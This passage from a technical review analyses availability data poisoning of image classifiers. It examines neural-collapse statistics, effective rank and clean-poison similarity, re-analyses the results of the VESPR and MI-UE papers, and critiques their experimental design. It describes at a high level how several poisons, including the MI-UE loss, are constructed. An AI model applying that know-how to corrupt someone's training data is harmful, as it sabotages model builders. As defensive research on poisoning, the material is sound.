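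The K−1 result requires subtracting the overall mean. Tirer and colleagues describe a model in which the collapsed class means are at right angles to one another before subtraction, so 100 classes have an effective rank of 100. If the overall mean instead accounts for 28% of the total squared length, as in the toy model, the squared version of effective rank is about 49 for 100 collapsed classes.

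Incomplete collapse raises the effective rank. Suppose the mean is subtracted and 20% of the variance remains within the 100 classes, spread evenly over 400 other directions. The squared version of the effective rank is then about 216. A poisoned encoder with tighter classes than a healthy one should therefore tend to have a lower effective rank. However, theory also predicts a value near 99 for clean data.

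A value well below 99 doesn't prove poisoning either. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained networks on clean images and counted the significant singular values of the class scores, which the classifier computes from the encoder's vectors. With ordinary settings, they found 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. When they made the scores small at the start of training, they found only 59 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 27 for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. This count is not an effective rank, but the results show that a training setting can remove many dimensions without any poison.

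### Small changes that move representations

Neural collapse describes how an encoder represents its training images, but clean-poison similarity also depends on how it represents slightly changed copies. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on clean images until they reached neural collapse, then altered the training images by up to 8 colour levels, the usual limit for poisons. Random noise of similar size hardly disturbed the collapse, but changes designed to raise the loss destroyed it. The networks misclassified images altered this way, and the images' vectors moved close to the mean of a wrong class. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports a similar movement for backdoors, in which the trigger moves images' vectors towards the target class.

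Adversarial poisons are changes of this kind, and such changes often transfer from one network to another, so a healthy encoder that never trained on the poison could have a low clean-poison similarity. At the extreme, its vectors for an image and the poisoned copy would be no more alike than its vectors for images of two different classes. Other poisons should shift a healthy encoder's vectors less. For example, Wu and colleagues' clean-trained network correctly classified nearly all images with one pixel changed, so most of their vectors probably stay near the right class mean.

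After adversarial training, however, Su and colleagues found that the clean and altered images had the same class means, arranged at equal angles as in neural collapse, although the altered images were more spread out. Within-class similarity and clean-poison similarity should therefore both be high. The same reasoning applies to a poisoned training set if the perturbation budget used in training is at least as large as the poison's, because the clean original then lies inside the neighbourhood that the network has to classify correctly.

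However, robust networks do not always collapse. TRADES, a related method, fits the clean images and penalises predictions that change when those images are altered. It left about ten times as much variation within classes as adversarial training did, and the class means did not reach the equal-angle arrangement.

### Which measurements need a clean-trained encoder

In supervised training, neither within-class similarity nor effective rank can identify poisoning without a baseline. The baseline should be an encoder with the same architecture and training settings, trained on clean images and measured on a comparable set of images.

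When no baseline is available, clean-poison similarity is more informative because it tests the poison's effect directly. If an image and its poisoned copy still have nearly the same vector after the common part is subtracted, the poison has little effect on that encoder. A low value shows only that the poison moves the vector. A researcher has to run the same pairs through a clean-trained encoder to find out whether the encoder learned this response from the poisoned data, especially if the poison is adversarial.

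The mutual-information theorem does not predict a particular clean-poison similarity. An encoder could map every poisoned copy to the opposite of its clean vector, which would give a similarity of −1 without losing any information.

### Contrastive training

Neural collapse comes from fitting labels. Contrastive training uses no labels, so its loss pushes apart even images of the same class. In a batch of 512 images from ten equally common classes, an encoder that detects only a class-wide pattern can narrow the search for the other view of an image to about 51 images. To reduce the loss further, it has to use features that differ among those images. Contrastive encoders should therefore have lower within-class similarity and higher effective rank than supervised ones, on both clean and poisoned data.

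*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) shows how adding labels to the contrastive loss can remove subclass detail, an effect called class collapse. Supervised contrastive training makes views of different images similar if their labels match. The paper's mathematical model uses a linear encoder, and each image combines a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature such as the background, and noise. Every solution with the lowest loss gives all training images of a class the same vector. Some of these solutions can still tell fluffy dogs from other dogs in new images, but the one with the smallest weights cannot.

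Xue and colleagues saw the same thing in a ResNet-18 trained with the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while its accuracy on the broad labels kept rising. Adding an unsupervised term to the loss raised the final accuracy on the finer classes from 26.11% to 41.37%. Lee, Oh and colleagues derive guidelines for balancing the supervised and unsupervised terms in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025).

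Contrastive training without labels has a different weakness, feature suppression, in which the encoder learns easy features instead of harder ones that describe the object. If the encoder has too few dimensions for all the features, the solution with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most across images. Xue and colleagues tested this by adding one random bit to each CIFAR-100 image. Accuracy on the 100 classes was 11.67% with a very narrow encoder and 38.51% with one 32 times as wide.

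Extra dimensions do not always help. Xue and colleagues also consider the case where the alterations used to make an image's two views disturb the class feature but preserve irrelevant features unique to that image. In their model, the solution with the smallest weights then leaves out the class feature completely, however many dimensions are available.

Contrastive poisoning, which survives cropping and colour shifts, could have the same effect. The theorems cover linear encoders and features unrelated to class, so they are only a rough guide to how a deep network responds to poison. They suggest a failure that within-class similarity and effective rank would miss. If every image carries its own poison pattern, an encoder can tell images apart by the patterns alone. Images of one class would then have dissimilar vectors spread over many dimensions, as they do in a healthy contrastive encoder.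 Clean-poison similarity could still expose the problem, because the clean copy of each image lacks the pattern.

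## A controlled comparison of training methods on seven poisons

Styborski and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have measured all three statistics on the same poisoned encoders. In a paper presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, they propose a defence against availability poisons and use the statistics to explain why some training methods resist poison better than others. They kept the architecture and poisons the same and changed the training method, so their results can show whether the statistics rise and fall with accuracy across methods.

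### Seven ways to train on poisoned images

Styborski and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on each of the seven poisons described earlier and averaged each statistic over the seven. Their main dataset, ImageNet-100, contains the first 100 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, with 130,000 training images and 5,000 test images. Guessing gives an accuracy of 1%. The seven training methods are:

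- Supervised training, with only random cropping and flipping.
- Supervised training with heavier augmentation, which adds the colour changes, greyscale and blur that contrastive training uses.
- Adversarial supervised training, which changes each colour value by up to 4 levels in ten small steps.
- Contrastive training with SimCLR, followed by a linear probe fitted on the poisoned images.
- Adversarial contrastive training, which alters one of the two views to raise the contrastive loss.
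- Joint training, which minimises the contrastive and supervised losses together.
- VESPR, the authors' own method, which adds adversarial changes to joint training.

VESPR chooses its adversarial changes using the supervised loss alone. For a view x₁ of an image with label y, it first searches for the change that most confuses the classifier, and then trains on the altered view and a second, unaltered view x₂:

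$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(x_1+\delta,\,y),\qquad \mathcal L=\tfrac12\,\mathcal L_{\text{con}}(x_1+\delta^*,\,x_2)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(x_1+\delta^*,\,y)$$

The reasoning is that a classifier trained on poisoned images depends heavily on the poison, so the change that raises its loss most should mainly disrupt the poison. The encoder then has to match the two views using whatever remains. Average accuracy fell from 55.37% to 52.27% when Styborski and colleagues replaced the adversarial changes with random noise, and to 53.25% when they used the contrastive loss to choose the changes.

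They also measured roughness, which is how far an encoder's vector can move when the image changes slightly. The measure comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which proves that a classifier for standard image datasets can be both accurate and robust if its output changes slowly around each image. The table shows all four statistics beside accuracy on clean test images, first after poisoned training (averaged over the seven poisons) and then after clean training.

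| Training method | Within-class similarity | Clean-poison similarity | Effective rank | Roughness | Accuracy, poisoned training | Accuracy, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.78 | 0.70 | 16.67 | 6180 | 21.41% | 77.66% |
| Supervised, heavier augmentation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 16.43 | 5868 | 41.54% | 75.48% |
| Adversarial supervised | 0.76 | 0.85 | 31.64 | 3312 | 44.29% | 69.76% |
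| Contrastive | 0.47 | 0.86 | 59.61 | 317 | 46.05% | 70.96% |
| Adversarial contrastive | 0.60 | 0.97 | 23.47 | 40 | 44.81% | 60.86% |
| Joint | 0.77 | 0.83 | 34.07 | 8546 | 51.17% | 79.66% |
| VESPR | 0.72 | 0.91 | 30.29 | 712 | 55.37% | 74.84% |

The average accuracies conceal large differences between poisons:

| Training method | Adversarial poisons | Contrastive poisoning | CUDA | Linearly separable patterns | One-pixel shortcut | Robust error-minimising noise | Error-minimising noise |
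|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.18% | 57.46% | 6.10% | 6.62% | 51.00% | 14.18% | 6.32% |
| Supervised, heavier augmentation | 16.54% | 60.40% | 17.30% | 49.30% | 63.68% | 49.08% | 34.46% |
| Adversarial supervised | 42.88% | 48.76% | 36.34% | 28.92% | 52.56% | 57.34% | 43.26% |
| Contrastive | 41.80% | 14.80% | 26.12% | 62.06% | 62.22% | 65.30% | 50.02% |
| Adversarial contrastive | 40.46% | 44.00% | 31.78% | 49.00% | 53.16% | 54.30% | 40.94% |
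| Joint | 28.82% | 58.38% | 21.82% | 52.36% | 70.14% | 70.02% | 56.68% |
| VESPR | 48.68% | 54.40% | 45.20% | 56.34% | 63.26% | 70.36% | 49.34% |

Contrastive training beats supervised training on every poison except contrastive poisoning, which was designed against it. In the supplement, Styborski and co-authors test three other label-free methods, which average between 45.09% and 49.38% and also do worst on contrastive poisoning. The poisons do much less damage to contrastive training on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images. There it averages 81.03%, compared with 32.58% for supervised training and 86.74% for VESPR.

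### Training curves and clusters

To show a shortcut forming, Styborski and colleagues tracked a supervised ResNet-18 during training on adversarial poisons. Early in training, clean-poison similarity dropped quickly and accuracy on the poisoned images rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy on their clean originals never improved. Contrastive training also left a large gap between poisoned and clean accuracy, so the researchers conclude that the contrastive encoder learned some of the poison along with real features.

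The falling curve shows that the encoder came to represent the clean and poisoned copies differently, but not that training on the poison caused this. Adversarial poisons can also move a clean-trained network's vectors, so the curve might fall during clean training too. The paper does not include a clean-training control.

A second illustration uses t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Styborski and colleagues plotted clean and CUDA-poisoned images from three classes of fish. After supervised or contrastive training, the poisoned images formed a tight cluster for each class, while the clean images of all three classes gathered together, far from these clusters. After VESPR training, most clean images overlapped with their poisoned copies.

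Within-class similarity would not reveal this foreign cluster, because it compares only poisoned images with one another, but clean-poison similarity would be low. The plot exaggerates how poorly the contrastive encoder separates clean images by class. After training on CUDA images, its classifier still labelled 26.12% of clean images correctly, against 1% for guessing, so their vectors must differ by class. Three kinds of fish would also lie fairly close together in many healthy encoders.

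Further plots in the supplement show that the effect varies by poison. Classes form looser clusters with adversarial poisons than with CUDA, and clean images usually lie nearer to their poisoned copies. Adversarial training brings clean images and their poisoned copies closer together for both poisons.

### Where the statistics and accuracy disagree

Styborski and colleagues note that heavier augmentation hardly changes within-class similarity or effective rank, while contrastive training changes both a lot. They conclude that the contrastive loss, not the augmentation used with it, makes an encoder record the details of each image instead of a shortcut common to the class. They interpret the higher effective rank and clean-poison similarity of contrastive encoders as signs that these encoders learn more features and are less influenced by the poison, which should help on clean images. They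 argue that joint training in VESPR separates the classes and that the adversarial changes make this separation depend on real features.

The augmentation results also count against this explanation. Heavier augmentation nearly doubled the accuracy of supervised training, from 21.41% to 41.54%, but within-class similarity (0.78 to 0.79) and effective rank (16.67 to 16.43) barely changed, so these two statistics alone would not have revealed the improvement. Clean-poison similarity did rise, from 0.70 to 0.79.

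The earlier toy model shows how an encoder can improve while within-class similarity barely changes. With supervised training, the similarity is 0.78, of which 0.51 comes from the poison's class pattern and 0.27 from other things the images have in common. With heavier augmentation, the similarity is 0.79, with 0.38 from the poison's class pattern and 0.41 from the other things. The poison therefore accounts for less of the similarity, and some of the increase in the other part could be due to real features of the objects.

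Colour changes probably explain much of the improvement. Accuracy rose most on linearly separable patterns and the two kinds of error-minimising noise, and much less on CUDA and adversarial poisons. Liu and colleagues found a similar split in supervised training on CIFAR-10. Converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy from about 24% under basic augmentation to 89.15% on error-minimising noise and 82.79% on linearly separable patterns, but barely changed accuracy on CUDA or adversarial poisons.

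Other comparisons between methods also don't fit the explanation. Joint training has almost the same within-class similarity as supervised training (0.77 and 0.78) but more than twice the accuracy. Adversarial supervised training is only about 3 points more accurate than heavier augmentation, although its effective rank is nearly twice as high. Joint training also has the roughest encoder but the second-highest accuracy.

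Adversarial contrastive training has the highest clean-poison similarity, 0.97, but three other methods are more accurate. Even when trained on clean images, it reaches only 60.86% accuracy, the lowest of the seven methods. A high clean-poison similarity does not guarantee good accuracy, because an encoder can be insensitive to the poison and still lack the features to tell the classes apart.

VESPR has about half the effective rank of contrastive training and is 9 points more accurate, but part of the accuracy difference comes from the classifiers. VESPR trains its classifier together with the encoder on adversarially altered images. For contrastive training, a linear probe is fitted after the encoder is trained, on poisoned images without those alterations. In the supplement, Styborski and co-authors froze the VESPR encoders, which kept all three statistics unchanged, and fitted the same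 kind of probe to them. Average accuracy fell from 55.37% to 46.40%, almost the same as contrastive training's 46.05%, and accuracy after CUDA poisoning fell from 45.20% to 20.50%.

With the same kind of probe, the contrastive encoders were more accurate than VESPR's on five of the seven poisons. The averages are similar mainly because contrastive training does so badly on contrastive poisoning. The authors suggest that the contrastive encoders' higher effective rank makes it harder for a new classifier to learn the poison shortcut. This would support effective rank as a diagnostic, but the evidence compares only two methods, which differ in many other ways.

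Styborski and colleagues report no correlations between the statistics and accuracy. A new calculation from their published averages gives these rank correlations across the seven methods:

| Statistic | Rank correlation with accuracy after poisoned training |
|---|---|
| Within-class similarity | −0.57 |
| Clean-poison similarity | +0.64 |
| Effective rank | +0.64 |
| Roughness | −0.25 |

The first three correlations have the signs expected from the paper's explanation, but seven methods are too few to establish any of them. Even if the methods were independent, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.79 for chance to produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. The methods are not independent, because they reuse the same few ingredients. Leaving out ordinary supervised training, which has by far the lowest accuracy, weakens the first three correlations to −0.37, +0.43 and +0.49.

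### The nearest-neighbour test

In the supplement, Styborski and co-authors also classify clean test images without a trained classifier. They compare each image's vector with those of 10,240 randomly chosen poisoned images and assign the class according to the 20 most similar. They describe the resulting accuracy as a distillation of within-class and clean-poison similarity. If poisoned images form tight classes and clean images lie close to their poisoned copies, most of a clean image's neighbours should belong to its own class.

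| Training method | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, poisoned training | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 21.25% | 70.31% |
| Supervised, heavier augmentation | 36.92% | 71.28% |
| Adversarial supervised | 42.68% | 68.79% |
| Contrastive | 36.15% | 56.48% |
| Adversarial contrastive | 30.26% | 41.88% |
| Joint | 50.02% | 78.20% |
| VESPR | 50.38% | 69.14% |

By the same kind of calculation as before, nearest-neighbour accuracy after poisoned training has a rank correlation of 0.00 with within-class similarity, +0.21 with clean-poison similarity and +0.86 with the product of the two. This supports the paper's idea that an encoder needs both properties at once, but only weakly, because there are only seven methods.

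The product is still higher for supervised training than for contrastive training (0.55 against 0.40), although contrastive training has the higher nearest-neighbour accuracy. One reason is that neither similarity measures how far apart the classes are. Nearest-neighbour accuracy depends on whether images of the right class are closer than all the others, so it can be high even for loosely clustered classes if they are far enough apart.

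The test also puts contrastive encoders at a disadvantage unrelated to poison. Even after clean training, adversarial contrastive encoders reach 41.88% with nearest neighbours and 60.86% with a linear probe. A probe can use the directions that separate the classes, while cosine similarity depends on every direction, including those that only distinguish images within a class.

### Accuracy lost to the poison

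Final accuracy depends on both how well a method works on clean images and how much the poison harms it. Subtracting each method's accuracy after poisoned training from its accuracy after clean training measures the harm more directly. The next table, calculated from the published results, sorts the methods by clean-poison similarity and gives this loss of accuracy in percentage points. The second of the three loss columns leaves out the three poisons for which the authors had a smaller dataset.

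| Training method | Clean-poison similarity | Loss, all seven poisons | Loss, four full-size datasets | Loss, nearest-neighbour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.70 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 49.1 |
| Supervised, heavier augmentation | 0.79 | 33.9 | 30.6 | 34.4 |
| Joint | 0.83 | 28.5 | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Adversarial supervised | 0.85 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| Contrastive | 0.86 | 24.9 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
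| VESPR | 0.91 | 19.5 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| Adversarial contrastive | 0.97 | 16.1 | 13.8 | 11.6 |

In all three columns, the loss shrinks at every step as clean-poison similarity rises, so the rank correlation is −1. The pattern also fits adversarial contrastive training, which resists the poison best but starts from the lowest clean accuracy. The order stays the same when VESPR uses the probe fitted on poisoned images, which gives it a loss of 23.3 points.

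A plausible reason for the pattern is that a classifier trained on poisoned images can work on clean ones only if the encoder gives both kinds of image similar vectors, which clean-poison similarity measures directly. Within-class similarity and roughness each have a rank correlation of +0.86 with the loss in the first column, while the correlation for effective rank is only −0.36.

The result is still tentative, because it comes from looking for patterns in seven published averages. Some of the differences are tiny, such as the one between 0.85 and 0.86. A method with low clean accuracy also has fewer points to lose. Measuring the share of clean accuracy each method keeps, instead of the points it loses, weakens the correlation slightly, to 0.93. The averages also don't show whether clean-poison similarity would identify the more harmful of two poisons under the same training method.

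### Gaps in the design

The most serious gap is the lack of statistics for encoders trained on clean images. Even without poison, theory predicts that supervised training produces tighter classes and lower effective rank than contrastive training. Comparing effective rank across training methods is also risky even for healthy encoders. The difference between effective ranks of 16.67 and 59.61 may therefore have little to do with poison.

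The training settings also differed. According to the supplement, the supervised encoders trained for 100 epochs and the contrastive ones for 200. The penalty on large weights was five times as strong in supervised training, and according to the theory of neural collapse, such penalties help make representations within a class more similar. These differences could explain some of the gap in within-class similarity and effective rank.

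The paper also gives no statistics for individual poisons, although they differ greatly in strength. Supervised training reaches 57.46% on contrastive poisoning and 51.00% on the one-pixel shortcut, but averages 8.28% on the other five. The overall clean-poison similarity of 0.70 therefore averages badly damaged encoders with much less damaged ones. If the encoders for the first two poisons had a similarity of 0.95, the other five would average 0.60.

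Contrastive poisoning may barely harm supervised training. On CIFAR-10 it leaves supervised accuracy at 93.59%, compared with 93.86% after clean training. On ImageNet-100 the drop is about 20 points, but the contrastive poisoning set has only 26,000 images, a fifth of the full set, because large images take so long to poison. The sets for adversarial poisons and error-minimising noise are equally small. Styborski and colleagues report no accuracy for clean training on 26,000 images, so their results cannot separate the effect of the poison from that of having less data.

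Huang and colleagues, from the same research group, attribute the weakness of the one-pixel shortcut to a different cause, the random cropping and resizing that are standard for ImageNet-100. A crop can remove the altered pixels, while most other poisons cover the whole image. In their tests, the shortcut stayed weak even after they enlarged it to five pixels.

Contrastive training on contrastive poisoning reached 14.80% accuracy. This encoder may have failed in the way that theory suggests within-class similarity and effective rank would miss. Individual results would be especially useful here, because the published averages combine this encoder with others that reached more than 60% accuracy and so cannot show whether it did.

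The captions of the statistics tables do not name the dataset. It is almost certainly ImageNet-100, because the seven methods match those in the ImageNet-100 accuracy table, while the CIFAR-10 accuracy table has only five. The paper also does not state whether the statistics come from training or test images. Its notation suggests training images, and a supervised network would be expected to form tighter classes on those than on new images.

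### What an effective rank of 16.67 could mean

The interpretation of effective rank depends on the number of classes in the dataset. After subtracting the mean, full neural collapse gives an effective rank of 99 for 100 classes and 9 for ten. The supervised average of 16.67 is far below the full-collapse value for ImageNet-100 but would be above it for CIFAR-10.

This does not mean that the encoders have lost most of the directions that separate the classes. The authors probably used squared singular values without subtracting the mean, and a long average vector lowers that version a lot. Suppose that the classes have fully collapsed, that the average vector accounts for a share m of the total squared length, and that the other 99 directions share the rest equally. Then

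$$\operatorname{erank}=\frac{99^{\,1-m}}{m^{m}(1-m)^{1-m}}$$

This equals 16.67 when m is about 0.54. The measured within-class similarity of 0.78 leaves about 22% of the squared length as variation within classes. If this variation spreads evenly over 400 directions, as in an earlier example, m, and so the average similarity between images of different classes, would have to be about 0.65. Between-class similarity can be this high because the encoder's outputs are never negative, but the paper does not report its value.

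The class means may also actually lie in far fewer than 99 dimensions. Even if they were evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, a linear classifier could still give the correct one of 100 classes the highest score every time. Some of Masarczyk and colleagues' clean-trained networks used well under 99 dimensions, so this can happen without poison. Measuring between-class similarity, or effective rank with the mean subtracted, would help to separate the two explanations. Comparing the results with those from a clean-trained encoder would show whether poison contributed to either.

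### Later measurements

No other group appears to have repeated these measurements. Huang and colleagues' 2026 paper repeats nearly all the accuracy figures for the methods the two papers share, but does not measure the three statistics. The one figure that differs is for contrastive training on contrastive poisoning, which reaches 18.76% instead of 14.80%, and the paper does not explain why. Neither paper reports error ranges, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

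Huang and colleagues also introduce a stronger poison, which blurs each class with its own filter and then partly undoes the blur. On ImageNet-100, it reduces accuracy to 9.30% for contrastive training and 1.98% for supervised training. The 46.05% average for contrastive training therefore depends on which seven poisons Styborski and colleagues chose. This poison would also be a good test of the statistics, because it works against both kinds of training but was not designed around the contrastive loss.

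The closest later measurement is by Liu and colleagues, who include the comparison with clean training that the 2024 study lacks. They computed within-class similarity for gradients instead of representations. For each clean CIFAR-10 training image, they took the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, then averaged the cosine similarity between gradients of images in the same class. The average over the ten classes was 0.15 for a ResNet-18 trained on clean images and between 0.32 and 0.68 for networks trained on eight different poisons. Every poison gave a higher value than clean training in every class. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of diversity in what the network learns from individual images.

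Their result does not show that the representations are also more alike, because the gradients could become more similar even if the representations did not. In the final linear layer, an image's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its representation, so the similarity of two gradients is the similarity of the errors times the similarity of the representations. A poisoned network misclassifies most clean images, and if it makes the same mistake on many images of a class, their errors point in similar directions. A clean-trained network has already fitted these images, and its remaining errors are small and varied.

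## Experiments that compare poisons or force features together

Styborski and colleagues changed the training method and averaged over seven poisons, whereas Zhu and colleagues changed only the poison. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the same way each time, with a clean-trained network as a baseline. They mainly measured the mutual information between the representations of clean images and of their poisoned copies, which is not one of the three statistics. Their theorem connects this mutual information to how tightly each class clusters. Like clean-poison similarity, it requires the unpoisoned originals.

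### Mutual information and lost accuracy

The comparison includes random noise, eight earlier poisons and a new one called MI-UE (mutual information unlearnable examples). Among the earlier poisons, neural tangent attacks replace the deep network in the two-level problem with a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. Stable error-minimising noise is another poison meant to remain effective under adversarial training. Game-theoretic poisons treat the poisoner and the trainer as players who move in turn. Transferable poisons use a contrastive encoder and a term that separates the classes, so that they also work against contrastive training.

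| Change to the training images | Clean test accuracy | Estimated mutual information | Drop from clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 0.7122 | – |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.6747 | 0.0375 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 0.6400 | 0.0722 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.94% | 0.6290 | 0.0832 |
| Neural tangent attack | 23.11% | 0.6126 | 0.0996 |
| Transferable poison | 11.25% | 0.6094 | 0.1028 |
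| Game-theoretic poison | 12.04% | 0.5895 | 0.1227 |
| Adversarial poison | 11.21% | 0.5871 | 0.1251 |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 14.78% | 0.5747 | 0.1375 |
| Autoregressive poison | 17.41% | 0.5622 | 0.1500 |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 0.4969 | 0.2153 |

Every poison lowers the estimated mutual information more than random noise does. Across the ten altered datasets, Zhu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the drop in mutual information and the loss of accuracy. Much of that correlation comes from the two extremes, random noise, which does almost no harm, and MI-UE, which was designed to reduce mutual information. Among the eight earlier poisons, the rank correlation is 0.57, below the threshold of about 0.74 for significance at the 5% level with eight items.

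Several pairs don't follow this order. Autoregressive poisons have the lowest estimate of the eight, yet four of the others reduce accuracy more. The neural tangent attack and the transferable poison have almost the same estimate (0.6126 and 0.6094), but accuracy is twice as high under one as under the other. Random noise lowers the estimate about half as much as error-minimising noise does, but it reduces accuracy by 0.34 points rather than 70.28.

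The estimate is even harder to interpret across training methods. Error-minimising noise lowered it by 0.0722 under ordinary training, where accuracy fell by 70.28 points, and by 0.0731 under adversarial training, where accuracy fell by only 0.53 points. Zhu and colleagues point out that random noise also lowers the estimate more under adversarial training, by 0.0524. Measuring each poison against random noise instead of clean data narrows the discrepancy but does not remove it, so no single threshold could separate harmful poisons from harmless ones.

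### How the estimates work, and why they are fragile

Mutual information depends on the joint distribution of two vectors, and with 512 coordinates each, no realistic number of images can fill that space. Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem to one dimension with a substitute called sliced mutual information:

$$\mathrm{SI}(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\varphi}\; I\big(\theta^\top Z;\ \varphi^\top Z'\big)$$

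Here θ and φ are random directions, drawn separately. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the clean and poisoned representations of the images in one class.
2. Draw a random direction for each of the two sets, and project every vector onto its direction, which leaves one number per image on each side.
3. Sort each set of numbers into 100 bins, count how often each pair of bins occurs together, and compute the mutual information from the counts.
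4. Repeat for 2,000 pairs of directions, average the results, and then average over the classes.

The third step has a large bias. Two sets of 100 bins make 10,000 pairs, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images, so most pairs of bins contain few images or none. These gaps look like a relationship between the two variables even when there is none. By a rough calculation with 5,000 images and natural logarithms, two unrelated variables would score about 0.5 instead of 0 if they were bell-shaped, and about 1 if they were spread evenly over the bins. All the estimates in the table lie between 0.50 and 0.71, so a large part of each may be bias. Subtracting the clean value does not cancel the bias, because it depends on the shape of the distribution, and a poison could move the estimate just by changing that shape.

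Sliced mutual information also depends partly on how many dimensions the representations use, which effective rank measures. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so projections onto them have little in common even if the clean and poisoned vectors are identical. For example, if a class's vectors follow a Gaussian distribution spread evenly over 512 directions, the sliced information between identical copies is only about 0.001, although the true mutual information is infinite. With ten directions, the sliced value is about 0.06.

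Because one estimator might mislead, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three others. One smooths the data instead of binning them, one uses distances to nearest neighbours, and one trains a small neural network. The values differed, but the broad trend was the same with every estimator: clean data had the highest values, the effective poisons had lower ones, and MI-UE had the lowest. The histogram bias alone therefore probably doesn't explain the trend. But all four estimators start from the same slices, so their agreement doesn't test the slicing step.

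### Shallow and deep networks

Zhu and colleagues then tested the same poisons on different networks. If a fall in mutual information causes the damage, a network whose representations barely change under poisoning should lose little accuracy. The table gives their results for two of the four poisons, with the drop in estimated mutual information relative to clean training in brackets.

| Network | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, error-minimising noise | Accuracy, MI-UE |
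|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39.13% | 32.09% (0.0372) | 36.60% (0.0377) |
| Two layers | 56.15% | 32.50% (0.0454) | 17.82% (0.0577) |
| Three layers | 62.41% | 29.63% (0.0479) | 11.43% (0.0693) |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% (0.0575) | 10.01% (0.1330) |
| VGG-11 | 91.44% | 26.34% (0.0718) | 10.98% (0.1586) |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% (0.0722) | 9.95% (0.2153) |

A linear classifier has no encoder, so its "representation" is the image itself. The poison can change each colour value by only 8 levels, which limits how much information it can remove. A deep encoder can amplify a small change in the pixels into a large change in the representation. This plausibly explains why the same poison lowers a linear model's accuracy by 2.5 points and a ResNet-18's by more than 84, and how a linear model trained on poisoned images can end up more accurate than a deep network trained on the same images.

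The trend is less convincing as evidence that lost information causes lost accuracy. Better networks have more accuracy to lose, so the loss would tend to grow down the table whatever the mechanism. The networks also differ in type as well as depth, since only the last three use convolutions. In the linear row, all four poisons lower the information estimate by nearly the same amount (0.0372 to 0.0378), but the accuracy loss ranges from 2.53 to 7.04 points, and the poison that does the most damage to a ResNet-18 does the least here. Robust error-minimising noise doesn't follow the trend between the first two rows, where the drop in information shrinks from 0.0378 to 0.0347 while the accuracy loss nearly doubles.

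Varying depth within one family of networks is a cleaner test. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the drop in mutual information for error-minimising noise grew from 0.0722 to 0.0886, and the accuracy loss grew from 70.28 to 72.23 points. For MI-UE, the drop in mutual information grew from 0.2153 to 0.2697, while accuracy stayed at the guessing rate. Three sizes of vision transformer, a different type of network, gave similar results. Mutual information fell more in deeper networks in these tests, but accuracy changed too little to show much about how it relates to either.

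### A poison designed to tighten classes

A stronger test of cause is to change the suspected cause directly. MI-UE comes close to this. Zhu and colleagues alternate between two steps, as in error-minimising noise. They train a network on the current poisoned images with the usual supervised loss, and then adjust the poison so that this network's vectors become more similar within each class and less similar between classes. For image j in a batch, the main term of the poison's loss is

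$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\neq y_j}\exp\big(z_j^\top z_k/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp\big(z_j^\top z_k/\tau\big)}\right)$$

where z is the vector of a poisoned image and τ = 0.1 sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The top sum covers images of other classes and the bottom sum covers images of the same class, so the loss falls when the first group moves away and the second moves closer. A smaller second term penalises straight-line distances between vectors. Removing each term in turn gave these accuracies:

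| Version of the poison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 9.95% | 1.17% | 1.03% |
| Similarity term only | 10.09% | 2.52% | 1.46% |
| Distance term only | 51.65% | 26.72% | 23.38% |

The similarity term accounts for nearly all of the poison's strength. Increasing the weight of the distance term from 0.1 to 10 weakened the poison, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.90%. Zhu and colleagues explain that normalisation layers rescale a network's features, which makes plain distances a poor target.

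However, the ablation does not isolate within-class similarity, because the similarity term it removes both pulls each class together and pushes the classes apart. The text describes the remaining distance term as a way to tighten classes, but the published formula adds up distances to every image in the batch, regardless of class. If the formula is taken literally, the weakened poison pulls all images together. It might fail because it doesn't separate the classes, and a poison without a separate pattern for each class gives the network no shortcut. Removing only the pull within classes, or only the push between them, would show which matters.

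The similarity term shapes the vectors of the network used to make the poison, but the victim is a new network, trained from scratch on the finished images with a loss that contains no such term. Poison made with a ResNet-18 still transfers well to other architectures, with a DenseNet-121 reaching 9.93% and a vision transformer 15.51%. The paper does not report the victims' within-class cosine similarity, but it plots the covariance of poisoned representations, which is lower for every poison than for clean data and lowest for MI-UE. This is consistent with tighter classes, but covariance also falls when the vectors get shorter, which does not affect cosine similarity.

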